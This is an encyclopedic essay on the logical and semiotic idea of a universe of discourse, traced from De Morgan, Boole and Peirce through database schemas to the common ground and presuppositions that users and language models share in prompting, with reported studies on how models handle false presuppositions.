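# Shared universe of discourse between users and language models

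## What a universe of discourse is

A universe of discourse is the domain of things that a speaker and a hearer take an utterance to be about. Logicians worked out the idea in the 1840s and 1850s, and database designers later borrowed it. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (Thellefsen, Dewi and Sørensen, 2025) applies it to prompts, the input that people give to large language models. In its account, which draws on semiotics, the study of signs and their interpretation, every prompt presupposes a universe of discourse that the user and the model share. The term has had more than one meaning, and whether a user and a model can share a universe of discourse depends on which meaning is used.

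### One sentence, several domains

Whether the sentence "Every patient has been tested" is true depends on which patients it covers. When a nurse says it at the end of a shift, it is true if all 24 people on the ward have been tested, even if someone on the floor above has not. A statistician may say it about 600 volunteers in a drug trial and be wrong, because three of them missed their appointments. A reader may say it about the patients in a novel set in a plague hospital and be right, although none of them ever lived. If it covered every patient in the world, it would almost certainly be false, whatever the test.

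These differences arise because the setting narrows the collection of things that "every" ranges over, while the grammar and the dictionary meaning of "patient" stay the same. Philosophers of language call this narrowing domain restriction, and it is so ordinary that people rarely notice themselves doing it. The word "patient" explicitly leaves out nurses and visitors, and the domain sets a further limit that usually goes unspoken. Which test the speaker has in mind also depends on the setting, but that is separate from the domain of "every". Because their domains differ, one of the nurse and the statistician could assert the sentence while the other denied it, and both could be right.

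### From De Morgan to Peirce

The British mathematician Augustus De Morgan needed a limit of this kind in the 1840s, when he was rebuilding the syllogism, the traditional form of argument from two premises to a conclusion. He wanted every term to have an opposite, but without a limit, the opposite of "Briton" includes stones, trees and books as well as the French. De Morgan's solution, described in Heinemann's *De Morgan and Logic*, was to place both terms inside what he called the "universe of a proposition, or of a name". If that universe is humans, everyone who is not a Briton is a foreigner, and the two terms together cover everyone.

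One of De Morgan's examples shows that what follows from a set of premises can depend on the universe. A beginner reasons that a man eats cheese and a mouse eats cheese, so a man is a mouse. The teacher replies that nothing follows from these premises. De Morgan held that they do imply that some things are neither men nor mice, namely all the things that do not eat cheese. If the universe contained only cheese-eaters, there would be no such things, and the teacher would be right.

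George Boole, another mathematician, gave the idea its present name. According to Corcoran's *The Principle of Wholistic Reference* (2004), Boole used the symbol 1 in 1847 for the universe, meaning the class of everything, whatever the topic. By 1854 he used it for the subject matter of the discourse at hand, which differs from one discussion to the next. Corcoran thinks Boole probably learned this from De Morgan, and compares the later symbol to the word "I", which keeps the same meaning but refers to a different person with each speaker.

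Boole (1854), in *The Laws of Thought*, wrote that every discourse has "an assumed or expressed limit", even when a mind is conversing with itself. People who talk of men may mean only civilized men, or men in the vigour of life, without stating the restriction. In Boole's account of communication, speakers begin with an understanding of the limits of their subject and use each name to direct the hearer to select certain things within those limits, "and thus is thought communicated." So a hearer who assumes different limits, and therefore a different universe of discourse, can follow the same instruction correctly and select different things.

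Boole also held that the whole universe of discourse is the ultimate subject of whatever people say within it, which Corcoran calls the principle of wholistic reference. Bertrand Russell disagreed in 1903, when he held that "all men are mortals" is plainly about men and nothing else. But the example of the patients supports Boole's view. Saying that every patient on the ward has had a test means that there is no untested patient anywhere on the ward, and nobody can check that without knowing where the ward ends.

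The dictionary entry *Universe of Discourse* (Peirce and Ladd-Franklin, 1902) gives the hearer a central role. Charles Sanders Peirce was an American philosopher whose theory of signs underlies the 2025 account of prompting, and Christine Ladd-Franklin was a logician and psychologist. *The significance-effect is a communicational effect* (Thellefsen, Sørensen and Thellefsen, 2011) quotes the entry's central passage, CP 2.536 in Peirce's *Collected Papers*, and treats a universe of discourse as a condition of successful communication. According to the passage, the circumstances in which someone puts forward a proposition show that it refers to some collection of individuals or possibilities. This collection "cannot be adequately described", and the speaker can only indicate it as something familiar to both parties. It may be the physical universe, the imaginary world of a play or novel, or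 a range of possibilities.

The nurse could describe whom she means more fully by saying "every patient on Ward 7". But many hospitals have a Ward 7, so she might have to add the name of the hospital, then the date, then whether a man who went home at noon still counts. Each addition uses words that have limits of their own, so sooner or later she has to rely on something her hearer already knows. If Peirce is right about this, a universe of discourse is never wholly in the text, which matters a good deal for a hearer, such as a language model, that has little besides the text.

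### The modern definition

Modern logic keeps Boole's variable universe and leaves out the speaker and the hearer. A universe of discourse, or domain, is a set D over which the variables of a formula range. The sentence about the patients becomes:

∀x (Patient(x) → Tested(x)), where x ranges over D

The formula means that for every x in D, if x is a patient, then x has had the test. It is true exactly when D contains no untested patient. Logicians and mathematicians normally state D at the outset so that nobody has to guess it. The choice of D can change whether a statement is true. For example, "No number multiplied by itself gives 2" is true if D is the set of whole numbers and false if D is the set of real numbers.

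People are often surprised that the formula is true if D contains no patients, because D then contains no untested patient. A nurse would hardly say of an empty ward that every patient has been tested. But a computer program that checks the formula against an empty list will return "true", and somebody who has opened the wrong file may conclude that all their patients have been tested.

### Writing the domain down

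Database designers had to get people and machines to work with the same domain, so they described it in advance. ISO's *Information processing systems* (1987), a technical report that ISO still treats as current, sets out the vocabulary. According to the scope text in GSO's *Information processing systems* (2017), the edition for the Gulf states, the designer begins by observing a selected portion of the world, the universe of discourse, and forming a mental abstraction of it. The designer then establishes a conceptual schema. *IRDS Conceptual Schema, Working Paper*, a document on systems for cataloguing an organisation's data, defines this as an ontology for the objects and relationships in a universe of discourse, along with the necessary propositions about them. The schema and the stored facts together describe the objects in the domain.

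In a hospital, the schema might define a patient as a person whom the hospital has admitted and not yet discharged, and require that each test result belong to exactly one patient. A search for untested patients then runs over the records, and anyone who has read the schema knows whom "every patient" covers. This agreement extends only to people in the records, so it leaves out an unregistered man on a trolley in the corridor, however ill he is. Peirce's point also still partly applies, because the clerks who enter the data need a common understanding of "admitted".

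A language model has no such schema. Users can ask it about the ward, the trial or the novel, and can switch between them mid-conversation without saying so.

### The wider sense used of prompts

Thellefsen and colleagues (2025) use "universe of discourse" more broadly, to include the language, topics and genres that both user and model can follow. A genre is a recognised kind of text or talk, such as a legal memo or a fairy tale. One of their examples is the prompt "Explain quantum entanglement in simple terms", which presupposes some physics and the practice of teaching beginners.

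It makes sense to widen the term because most prompts are requests, and the logical definition is of little use for them. "Write a haiku about autumn" is neither true nor false of any domain, and it contains no quantifier such as "every". Yet the exchange will fail if the recipient does not know what a haiku is. Genre can also determine the domain in the older, logical sense. A prompt that opens with "Once upon a time" moves the conversation from the physical universe to an imaginary one, as in Peirce's example of the novel.

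The wider sense, though, also blurs the distinction between a means of talking, such as a language or a genre, and what the talk is about, which is the domain in the logical sense. Two parties can share a language and a genre without sharing a domain. The nurse and the statistician both speak English, know medicine and know what a status report is, but they have different people in mind. Sharing in the wider sense is also a matter of degree, because a party can follow a topic more or less well, whereas a given person either belongs to the set D or does not.

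If a model writes fluent English, answers medical questions correctly and produces a well-formed discharge summary, that is strong evidence that it shares a universe of discourse with a doctor in the wider sense, but weak evidence that its statements and the doctor's are about the same 24 patients.

### Where a language model gets its side

What a model can bring to a shared domain comes from its training and from the material it has before it when it answers.

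Training starts with a very large body of text, including web pages, books, articles and computer code. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Its early predictions are close to random. An algorithm compares them with the tokens that actually came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those tokens more probable. It repeats this over an enormous number of passages. The words likely to come next in a nursing manual differ from those likely to come next in a trial report or a hospital novel, and the model learns to predict all three. It has therefore learned something relevant to each of the domains in which people speak of "every patient". But it doesn't have the list of people on the ward this afternoon, who may have fallen ill long after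 the developers collected their text.

A model with only this training is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering people, so developers train it further on answers. They give it examples of requests with good replies. They also have it write replies, which people, other models or automatic checks score, and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. This later training probably strongly influences how a model interprets a request that doesn't specify the domain. A question about patients with no other context usually gets an answer about real patients, and a vague question may get a request for clarification. These defaults reflect what suited the developer and the raters across many conversations, which may not be what an individual user had in mind.

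The model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything specific to the occasion has to reach it through the context window, which is the text the model has before it when it answers. The context window holds the prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, any uploaded files, and the results of any web searches or database queries the model makes. It may also hold a system prompt, a set of instructions that usually comes from the company offering the service and that the user often cannot see. Thellefsen and colleagues note that phrases such as "the text above" or "your second point" point to something in the conversation. Such references are fairly reliable because what they point to is in the context window. When a nurse types "the patients here", however, she is referring to people, and the model has at most some text about them.

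Suppose she uploads a list she exported at noon and asks whether every patient has been tested. The list has a result beside each of its 22 names, so the model answers yes. Two more patients arrived at one o'clock, and nobody has tested them. The answer is true of the patients on the list but not of everyone on the ward, even though neither she nor the model misunderstood any of the words.

Cases like this raise three questions about users and models. The most basic is whether they have the same domain, which depends partly on whether their words refer to the same things and whether they have the same concepts. The second is whether each side knows that the domain is the same, since it could be the same by luck. Peirce's speaker could count on something familiar to both parties, but the nurse cannot tell from a "yes" which patients it covered. The third question is what happens when the domains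 differ, including whether anyone notices and how the two sides get back to talking about the same thing.

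## Peirce's conditions for communication, applied to prompts

Two people who speak the same language can still fail to communicate if one of them has never come across what the other is talking about. Peirce included this point in his theory of signs, and Thellefsen and colleagues later made familiarity with the subject one of three conditions for communication. Two members of that team applied the conditions to prompts in 2025, which raised the question of what a language model can have come across.

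### A prompt as a sign

Peirce defined a sign as "something which stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity" (quoted in Educology's online reference entry *Sign*). The definition involves a sign, its object and its interpretant. Suppose the curator of a maritime museum gives a model this prompt: "Write a label for the crane in our east gallery." The sign is the text she typed, and its object is the crane. The interpretant is the effect the text has on its interpreter, the model. Here, that effect is the model's processing of the prompt and the label it writes.

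Peirce also distinguished two aspects of the object. The immediate object is the object as the sign represents it, which in the curator's prompt is only a crane without a label in an east gallery. The dynamical object is the crane on the gallery floor, a hand-cranked dockside machine from 1890 with a repaired jib. In a 1909 remark quoted in *C. S. Peirce on Interpretation and Collateral Experience* (Bergman, 2010), Peirce said that a sign cannot express its dynamical object but can only indicate it and leave the interpreter to find it through experience gained elsewhere. He added that it would be useless to discuss what Theodore Roosevelt was really like with somebody who had just arrived from Mars and had never heard of him.

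Thellefsen and colleagues (2025) draw the distinction slightly differently for prompts. For them, the immediate object is the user's intention, as far as the prompt encodes it, and the dynamical object is the wider reality or body of knowledge the user wants to reach. On their version, the curator's wish for something short enough to fit on a card belongs to the immediate object if the word "label" conveys it.

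When the curator reads the label, it becomes a sign for her, and her reaction is a further interpretant. This is why they treat prompting as a chain of signs instead of a single input and output.

### The DynaCom model

The Dynamical Communication Model (DynaCom) dates from 2011 and grew out of an observation about technical terms. The word "activity" conveys more precise and better organised knowledge to an occupational therapist than to an outsider, and an X-ray picture conveys more to a surgeon than to a layman. A sign communicates more to an interpreter who already knows more about it, which Thellefsen and colleagues call the significance-effect.

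In their model, communication succeeds when the interpreter takes the sign as the utterer (the speaker or writer) intended, at least well enough to act on it. They list three conditions:

- The communication takes place within a universe of discourse.
- The utterer and the interpreter share collateral experience.
- A cominterpretant occurs.

The account of the universe of discourse relies on Peirce's dictionary entry. Collateral experience is Peirce's term for prior acquaintance with what a sign is about. If somebody says "the Gunners are no. 1", the hearer must already know that the Gunners are the English football club Arsenal and what being number one implies, or the sentence is meaningless to them. They could not work out who the Gunners are from English grammar.

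The hearer doesn't need to know much, however. Bergman points out that the hearer need not even have experience of the object itself, as long as their experience gives them somewhere to start. For example, a person who knows about the president of Finland has a reasonable starting point for a conversation about the president of the United States.

People may need to share only a little to understand each other. In Peirce's example, two Englishmen meet on a train and discuss Charles II. One might picture a pleasure-loving king with spaniels and the other a king during the Great Fire of London. According to Bergman, their common background still ensures that they are talking about the same man, and it helps that they leave a lot vague. If one of them objected that Charles was a different man on different days and demanded to know which one the other meant, the conversation might stop.

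Peirce described the cominterpretant in a letter he drafted in 1906 to Victoria Welby, a British philosopher of language. He placed an intentional interpretant in the utterer's mind, an effectual interpretant in the interpreter's mind, and a communicational interpretant, or cominterpretant, in a mind into which those two minds have to be "fused" for any communication to take place. The cominterpretant consists of whatever must be "well understood between utterer and interpreter at the outset" for the sign to work. For the Englishmen, this would include the fact that they are talking about a past king of their own country.

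### One prompt in six stages

Thellefsen and colleagues (2025) divide prompting into six stages, and the curator's prompt can fail in a way that involves all of them. In Stage 1, before she types anything, she notices a gap, an exhibit without a label, and forms an intention she hasn't yet put into words. She draws on her experience of the museum and of what the model can usually do to choose the words. At Stage 2, the prompt exists as a sign, typed on a particular afternoon and following the general conventions of English requests.

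At Stage 3, the model processes the prompt, and the process of settling what the communication is about begins. The effectual interpretant is the internal computational state that the prompt produces. Nothing in the context window mentions ships or docks, and a museum may well own a stuffed bird, so at Stage 4 the model replies with 80 words on the common crane, its wingspan and its migration. This reply is a new sign with the model as its utterer, and the curator interprets it by comparing it with what she wanted.

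Since it doesn't close the gap, she goes on to Stage 5 and types a correction: "Not the bird. It's a hand-cranked dockside crane from 1890." Stage 6 covers everything from there until she reaches a stable interpretation that gives her what she was after, including her request to cut the last sentence. Thellefsen and colleagues write the whole chain as follows:

S₁ → I₁/S₂ → I₂/S₃ → I₃/S₄ → …

S stands for a sign and I for an interpretant. The slash means that each interpretant gives rise to the next sign, as when the model's interpretation of the prompt becomes the reply that the curator reads.

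In their own, milder example of a correction, a user asks for a description of walking through a foggy forest at dawn, gets something generic, and asks for a more poetic version with sensory details. The prompt and the response are about the same forest, so far as there is one, and the correction concerns only how to describe it.

At Stage 1, they say, the user's intention and choice of words presuppose the shared universe of discourse. Their quantum physics example is meant to show that a prompt leaves out nearly all the information needed to answer it, and works only if the recipient already has that information. Otherwise, they say, the reply may be irrelevant or incoherent.

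That seems right, but quantum physics is an easy case for a language model. Entanglement is the same everywhere, and physicists and teachers have explained it in print thousands of times. The crane is a single object in one room, and perhaps nobody has written about it except in the museum's own files. The quantum physics example therefore supports the claim that prompts depend on an unstated background, but it gives much less reason to think that a model has that background when the user asks about something local.

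Timing is also a difficulty, because at Stage 1 the model hasn't received anything yet and the curator can only assume what Thellefsen and colleagues call a shared universe. Her assumption is correct in their wide sense of the term, since she and the model can both follow English, museum labels and both kinds of crane. In the logical sense, they don't share a domain until Stage 5, and then only because a bird is such an obvious mistake. If the model had described a steam crane instead, a busy curator might have printed the label.

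### From "share" to "possess"

In 2011, Thellefsen and colleagues applied the significance-effect to "communication between human agents" and wrote that utterer and interpreter "must share" collateral experience. In 2025, Thellefsen and colleagues wrote that the two "must possess" it, citing the 2011 paper without commenting on the change in wording. They add that in prompting this experience is asymmetrical: the user draws on lived experience, a feel for the culture and awareness of the situation, while the model relies on statistical associations from its training data.

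The new condition is much weaker. Suppose the person who hears "the Gunners are no. 1" is a retired artillery officer with no interest in football. He speaks perfect English, has thirty years' experience of gunners, and knows what it means to be number one, so he takes the remark as a compliment to his old regiment. He and the speaker both have plenty of collateral experience, but communication fails because their experience leads them to think of different things. The model that wrote about the bird was in the same position, as it had a lot of information about cranes.

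So the argument fails if "possess" is all that the condition requires. Thellefsen and colleagues partly fix this by saying that successful prompting "hinges on the alignment of these experiences". Alignment could mean just that what each side brings leads to the same object, since it doesn't require the two sides to have had similar lives. That is also the most sensible reading of "share" in the case of Charles II, and it makes the asymmetry harmless. A curator who has walked past the crane for ten years and a model that has its catalogue record would both pick out the same crane.

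The only sign Thellefsen and colleagues offer that the two are aligned is that the reply meets the user's expectations, as when a haiku about autumn resonates with the person who asked for it. They also find the cominterpretant in the user's evaluation of the output, whereas Peirce placed it at the outset, among the things that must already be understood. If the user's satisfaction is the only evidence that the conditions hold, the claim that communication succeeds when the conditions hold is nearly circular. Satisfaction can also mislead, as it would for the curator who prints the label about the steam crane.

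A smaller problem is that they attribute an intentional interpretant to the model in Stage 4. Peirce located that interpretant in the mind of the utterer, and they hold that a model has no consciousness or intentionality. They could reply that they use the term in a purely functional sense, to mean that the model's output fits some of the user's goals better than others. That would be enough for the chain to continue, but it would no longer be the interpretant Peirce described.

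### Reading about madmen

Peirce used "collateral observation" to mean previous acquaintance with what a sign denotes. He distinguished this from "acquaintance with the system of signs", such as knowing the language, which is a prerequisite for getting any idea from a sign. The distinction looks bad for language models. *The Essential Peirce*, a selection of his writings, dates this passage (CP 8.179) to 1909, although the 2011 paper places it in his 1903 review of a book by Welby.

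A model trained only on text seems to have a superb acquaintance with the system of signs and no acquaintance with anything else. It would always fail the condition of collateral experience if reading could not supply such experience. But Peirce allows for reading in a part of the passage that Thellefsen and colleagues do not quote. To understand the sentence "Hamlet was mad", he says, one must know that people are sometimes in that strange state, so one "must have seen madmen or read about them". It is better still to know what Shakespeare's notion of insanity was. Peirce counts all of this as collateral observation.

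A person can get collateral experience by reading. Knowing a language is different from knowing what people have reported in it, but a model learns both from the same text. It can produce grammatical sentences containing the word "mad", and it can also describe how people with delusions behave and how Elizabethan writers thought of melancholy. The second ability seems to be what Peirce wanted from someone who had read about madmen.

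Elsewhere Peirce seems to deny that reading can furnish acquaintance. In the text that Educology reproduces, he says that a sign can represent its object and tell about it, but "cannot furnish acquaintance with or recognition of that Object". Bergman's discussion suggests a way to reconcile the two claims. He notes that people first become acquainted with Hamlet through signs, just as they do with people in the newspapers, but that the signs have to connect Hamlet to things they already know, such as kings, Denmark and the theatre. Similarly, someone who reads about madness already knows people and has probably seen them frightened or confused, and the text extends that acquaintance.

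A model trained only on text also learned about kings and Denmark from text. Whatever earlier acquaintance it needed to understand one text came from reading others. But people wrote those texts, and many of them had seen the things they wrote about. The question is therefore whether this acquaintance must ultimately rest on the interpreter's own experience or can rest on other people's. Peirce's remark about madmen doesn't settle this, because the readers he had in mind were human. Externalists about reference, who hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's community, have a reason to accept other people's experience.

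### Whether a model has a world in common with its users

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that language models lack the underlying acquaintance. An infant learns to talk by interacting with a community of language users and with the world they share. Everything adults do with language, including writing emails and giving lectures, builds on this. A language model by itself only continues text. It is likely to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first is a fact about the physical world and the second a fact about Tolkien's imaginary one, but Shanahan holds that this distinction does not appear at the level of what the model does.

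This bears on universes of discourse because the physical universe and the world of a novel are two of Peirce's examples. Bergman reports that Peirce thought no description can distinguish fact from fiction. A model still treats the two differently, because writing about the Moon landing continues in different ways from writing about the Shire, and a model that mixed them up would predict badly. But a model without tools can't check whether a claim is true. Someone who doubts that Burundi is south of Rwanda can consult a map or ask a person who has been there, while the model can only produce more text. Shanahan's conclusion is about belief and knowledge, and he takes no stand on whether a model's words have meaning. A model could fail his test for belief and still write a label about the right crane.

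Durt makes a related argument in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, using a distinction from linguistics. Co-text is the text surrounding a word, while context also includes the situation, what people are doing, and the world they live in. Durt thinks that when developers say a model is good at using context, they mean co-text. The computer scientist Christopher Manning has argued that models learn meanings from connections between words, just as someone learns part of the meaning of "shehnai" by hearing that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt objects that people can do this only because they already understand "oboe" and "Indian" from a wider context. Someone who knew only the relations between words would be like a person who had memorised which Chinese characters follow which without knowing what any of them meant.

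Durt asks how far co-text can compensate for the context that models lack, and he thinks it does so remarkably well. The patterns in co-text come from people using language in real situations, so they reflect much of the missing context. He does not conclude that models merely parrot their training data, and his view is compatible with most of what Thellefsen and colleagues say about quantum physics or haiku.

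### Vagueness, images and tools

Defenders of a shared universe can reply that communication doesn't need much of a shared world. The Englishmen on the train understand each other with a common background and a lot of vagueness, though neither ever met the king. Similarly, the curator and the model could disagree about what the crane lifted, or leave the matter open, and still be discussing the same machine.

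But vagueness can hide a failure of reference as well as prevent one. If one of the travellers had been Spanish, he might have taken "Charles the Second" to be the Charles II who ruled Spain from 1665 to 1700. Both kings reigned in the 1670s and neither left a legitimate child, so the two men could have agreed for some time without noticing that they meant different kings. Vagueness helps only when something else has already picked out the object. For Englishmen, their common national history did this. A model has something similar for well-known people and things, because it has learned from text in which people use their names. For "the crane in our east gallery", the identifying information has to come through the context window.

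Current models can get that help in ways a text-only model cannot, because they take images as input, search databases, run programs and, in some systems, control machines. If the curator attaches a photograph of the crane, the model is very unlikely to write about a bird. This fits Peirce's view that description alone can never fix which object is meant. He thought an index was also needed, a sign with a real connection to its object, such as a weathercock that the wind turns. A photograph is an index too, because light from the crane produced it.

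Shanahan anticipated several of these replies. He agreed that a system that consults outside sources or acts through a robot comes closer to a human speaker than the bare model does. But he cautioned that a model that says "This is a picture of a dog" may be responding to the kennel beside the dog, because the two often appeared together in training. He also discussed SayCan, a robot system in which a language model suggested actions, such as finding a sponge, and a separate module used the robot's sensors to judge which ones were feasible. He thought its use of language was too limited to compare with a human's. That objection is much weaker now that models carry out long and varied tasks with tools. But, as he also pointed out, models still learn language mostly from recorded data rather than by growing up among other speakers.

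Durt objects more broadly that sensors and motors would only give a language model "more co-text", meaning data that relates to other data, and that it makes no fundamental difference to the model whether the data is real or synthetic. This argument seems to count against people too, since the human brain also receives signals that it relates to other signals, and a good enough simulation would presumably fool a person. Durt can answer that the world is already meaningful to babies before they learn any words, and that the model lacks this. That may be true, but it is a claim about how babies develop, and it doesn't follow from the format of the model's input.

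Shanahan's way of putting the problem is more useful because people can check it by taking away the kennel and seeing whether the model still finds the dog. Peirce suggested something similar when he described a man walking down Wall Street, debating with himself whether the external world exists, until another man knocks him down. A model that runs a program and gets an error message also meets some resistance. But Peirce was writing about the conscious experience of being hit, so it's unclear how much importance he would have given an error message.

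Whether a model has collateral experience depends on the exchange as well as on the model. The same model may have it for Charles II but lack it for the crane until the curator attaches a photograph, and it may lose it again later. Thellefsen and colleagues (2025) say that users keep updating their picture of the model from one exchange to the next. The model retains information from an earlier exchange only if that exchange is still in its context window or the service has stored notes about it, so the curator may have to explain about the crane again next month.

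### What would count against the account

In their conceptual 2025 paper, Thellefsen and colleagues use prompts as illustrations and report no experiment, so they give no evidence that prompts fail when one of the conditions is missing. Testing this would require measuring the conditions before looking at the outcome.

Researchers could test this at the museum with 100 well-known objects and 100 that appear only in the museum's own records. They would write down in advance which object each prompt is about. A model would then write labels from prompts with the same wording, some accompanied by the object's catalogue record and others by an equal amount of extra instruction on how to write labels. Staff who know the collection would judge whether each label described the right object. If collateral experience matters, labels for the obscure objects should be wrong more often, and the records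 should help much more than the instructions. Finding neither effect would be strong evidence against that condition, at least for prompts. If labels were still wrong when the model had the full record and could follow the request, the conditions would not be enough. Researchers could attribute those errors to missing alignment only if they had a way to measure alignment beforehand.

Invented objects would be a harder test of Peirce's claim that no description is enough by itself. Suppose a prompt describes a crane that folds up like an umbrella, which nobody has built or written about, and the model writes a good label for it. To keep Peirce's claim, one would have to say that the model's acquaintance with ordinary cranes and umbrellas counts as collateral experience. Bergman's reading allows this, since the experience need not be of the object itself. But if the condition is that easy to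 meet, very few prompts would fail it, and it would explain little about why some prompts go wrong.

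## What a prompt takes for granted

Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she had sent one message to both of them, Fred could write to Barney "Where shall we take her for lunch?" and expect him to know who "her" was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) opens with these two cases. Only the joint message makes Betty's visit part of the common ground, the information that the parties to a conversation presume they share. The idea goes back at least to Peirce, who held that a sign works only if speaker and hearer already understand certain things in common.

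Users and models are often in the position of Fred and Barney after the separate emails. A clinic's system prompt may include its new closing time, which a patient has also read on the door. When she asks for "the last appointment before you close", she and the model both have the right time. But she can't see the system prompt, and nothing in the conversation shows the model that she has seen the new time.

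### Eight possible worlds

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker represented common ground as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be. The context set contains every world that is compatible with everything the parties presume:

C = {w : every presumed proposition is true in w}

Suppose Betty and Barney agree that today will be dry but haven't settled whether it will be warm enough to swim. Their context set C contains warm dry worlds and cold dry worlds, but no wet ones. If Betty then reports a forecast of 24°C and says it will be warm enough, and Barney accepts this, the cold worlds are removed from C. In general, accepting an assertion of p removes the worlds in C where p is false.

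A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted instead of asserting. The context set C satisfies a presupposition q if q is true in every world in C. Linguists often identify presuppositions by turning a sentence into a question or a negative and checking what it still takes for granted. For example, "Did you shorten the second consent form?" and "Don't shorten the second consent form" both presuppose that there is a second consent form.

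Suppose the coordinator of a clinical trial gives a model the prompt "Shorten the second consent form to fit the new rule." She takes at least three things for granted:

- The trial has a second consent form.
- There is a new rule about the length of consent forms.
- The wording of the trial's forms can still change.

No particular word signals the last of these assumptions, but the request would be pointless if the ethics committee had already frozen the wording. Each of the three assumptions can be true or false regardless of the others, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds.

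| World | Second form? | New rule? | Wording can change? | Open for the coordinator | Open for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | no |

The coordinator wrote both forms, read the rule this morning and has permission to revise the wording, so only world 1 is open for her. She has uploaded the two forms, which rules out worlds 5 to 8 for the model. But the rule is newer than the model's training data, and nothing in the context window except the prompt mentions the rule or the committee, so worlds 1 to 4 remain open for the model. All four contain a second form, but only two contain a new rule, and the wording can change in only two.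 Strictly speaking, a conversation has one context set, and the last two columns show what each party has grounds to think it is.

If she had begun with "A rule that took effect on Monday limits consent forms to two pages", that assertion would have removed worlds 3 and 4. With only the prompt, the model can still reach world 1 by treating the rule and the permission as real. The two columns would then match, but only because the table doesn't record what the rule says. If the limit could be two, three, four or five pages, world 1 divides into four worlds, and only one of them is open for the coordinator. A model that cut the form to four pages would have accepted everything on her list and still broken the two-page limit.

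### How a presupposition gets accepted

David Lewis, another philosopher, described in 1979 how hearers come to accept what a speaker takes for granted. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) explains his comparison of conversation with baseball. A conversation has a score, which tracks what people have said, what they take for granted and which moves are in order. Unlike in baseball, the score can change to make a faulty move acceptable, which Lewis called accommodation. If a colleague says she has to take her dog to the vet, people who didn't know she had a dog will usually just accept that she does. They are less likely to do this if she says she has to take her penguin, an example from *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025).

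A hearer who has doubts about the penguin needs to say so, because an ordinary reply such as "I hope it's nothing serious" leaves the presupposition unchallenged. Likewise, if a model returns a shortened form without comment, the coordinator will reasonably conclude that the rule posed no problem. The model has accommodated the rule in its behaviour, whether or not anything inside it amounts to accepting that the rule exists. Because it usually receives the whole prompt before replying, it can't show doubt halfway through her sentence, as a colleague might. A model with web access could look the rule up first. It would then have evidence and wouldn't need to accommodate the rule.

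Accommodation can also leave open how much to accept. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) discusses the sentence "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit." A hearer might accept that John has a wetsuit, or only that he has one if he is a diver. The cautious reading rules out only the possibility that John is a diver without a wetsuit, while the stronger reading also rules out the possibility that he is a non-diver without one. Under the cautious reading, someone who wants to borrow a wetsuit from John can't assume he has one.

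### False presuppositions

Accommodation does no harm if the presupposition is true. To see how models handle false ones, Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 prompts in German that placed politicians at rival parties' conferences. One asked whether the right-wing AfD resented that Tino Chrupalla, one of its leaders, had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. The researchers chose scenarios they expected people to reject outright, but didn't test this on people. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its responses, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. All three models are now old, and the two that did worst are small.

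In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested newer models that can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They took about 13,000 claims and phrased each at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims, averaged over the five strengths, and between 37% and 70% at the greatest strength. These figures count neutral responses as failures, and a model might treat a demand for a supporting article as a writing exercise, so they probably overstate how often a false presupposition went unnoticed. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which two of the models had supported false claims, and in 57% of them the reasoning had expressed uncertainty.

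A model might also accept a false presupposition because it has no information to the contrary. *PhantomBench* (2026) helps to separate ignorance from accommodation. It tested 23 models with questions about more than 60,000 terms and entities that don't exist. Models could often recognise that something didn't exist when asked whether it existed, but they did worse when a question about some other attribute took its existence for granted. Since the models often had what they needed to reject the term, ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

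Models also vary a great deal in how often they accept a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a model built to run on users' own devices answered 69% of 110 false-premise questions as if the premise were true. That rate was more than 40 percentage points higher than any other small model's in the comparison, so developers seem to have considerable influence over this behaviour.

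An obvious remedy is to have the model check every presupposition before answering. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that this usually makes answers worse overall. Methods that caught more false presuppositions also "corrected" more true ones. In a sample of 100 questions that people had really put to chatbots, only about 13% contained a false presupposition. The researchers therefore scored each method as follows:

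expected score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

V_F is a method's average score, from 1 to 5, on questions with a false presupposition, and V_T is its average on the rest. Answering the question directly got the best weighted score across the two, even though direct answers rarely rejected any presupposition. Ordinary questions carry much more weight, so a method that loses 0.1 points on them has to gain about 0.67 points on the others to make up for it. Fact-checking was the weakest step, because the checkers tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 96% of false presuppositions but accepted only 31% of true ones.

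So accommodating by default is a sensible policy for most questions, much as it is for people hearing about a colleague's dog. The case for it is weaker in medicine. The formula treats a needless correction as just as bad as an equally low-scoring failure to correct a dangerous mistake, and Wang and colleagues note that people without medical training may ask more questions that rest on false assumptions. The sample of 100 is also small, so the true share in ordinary conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

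### Missing information

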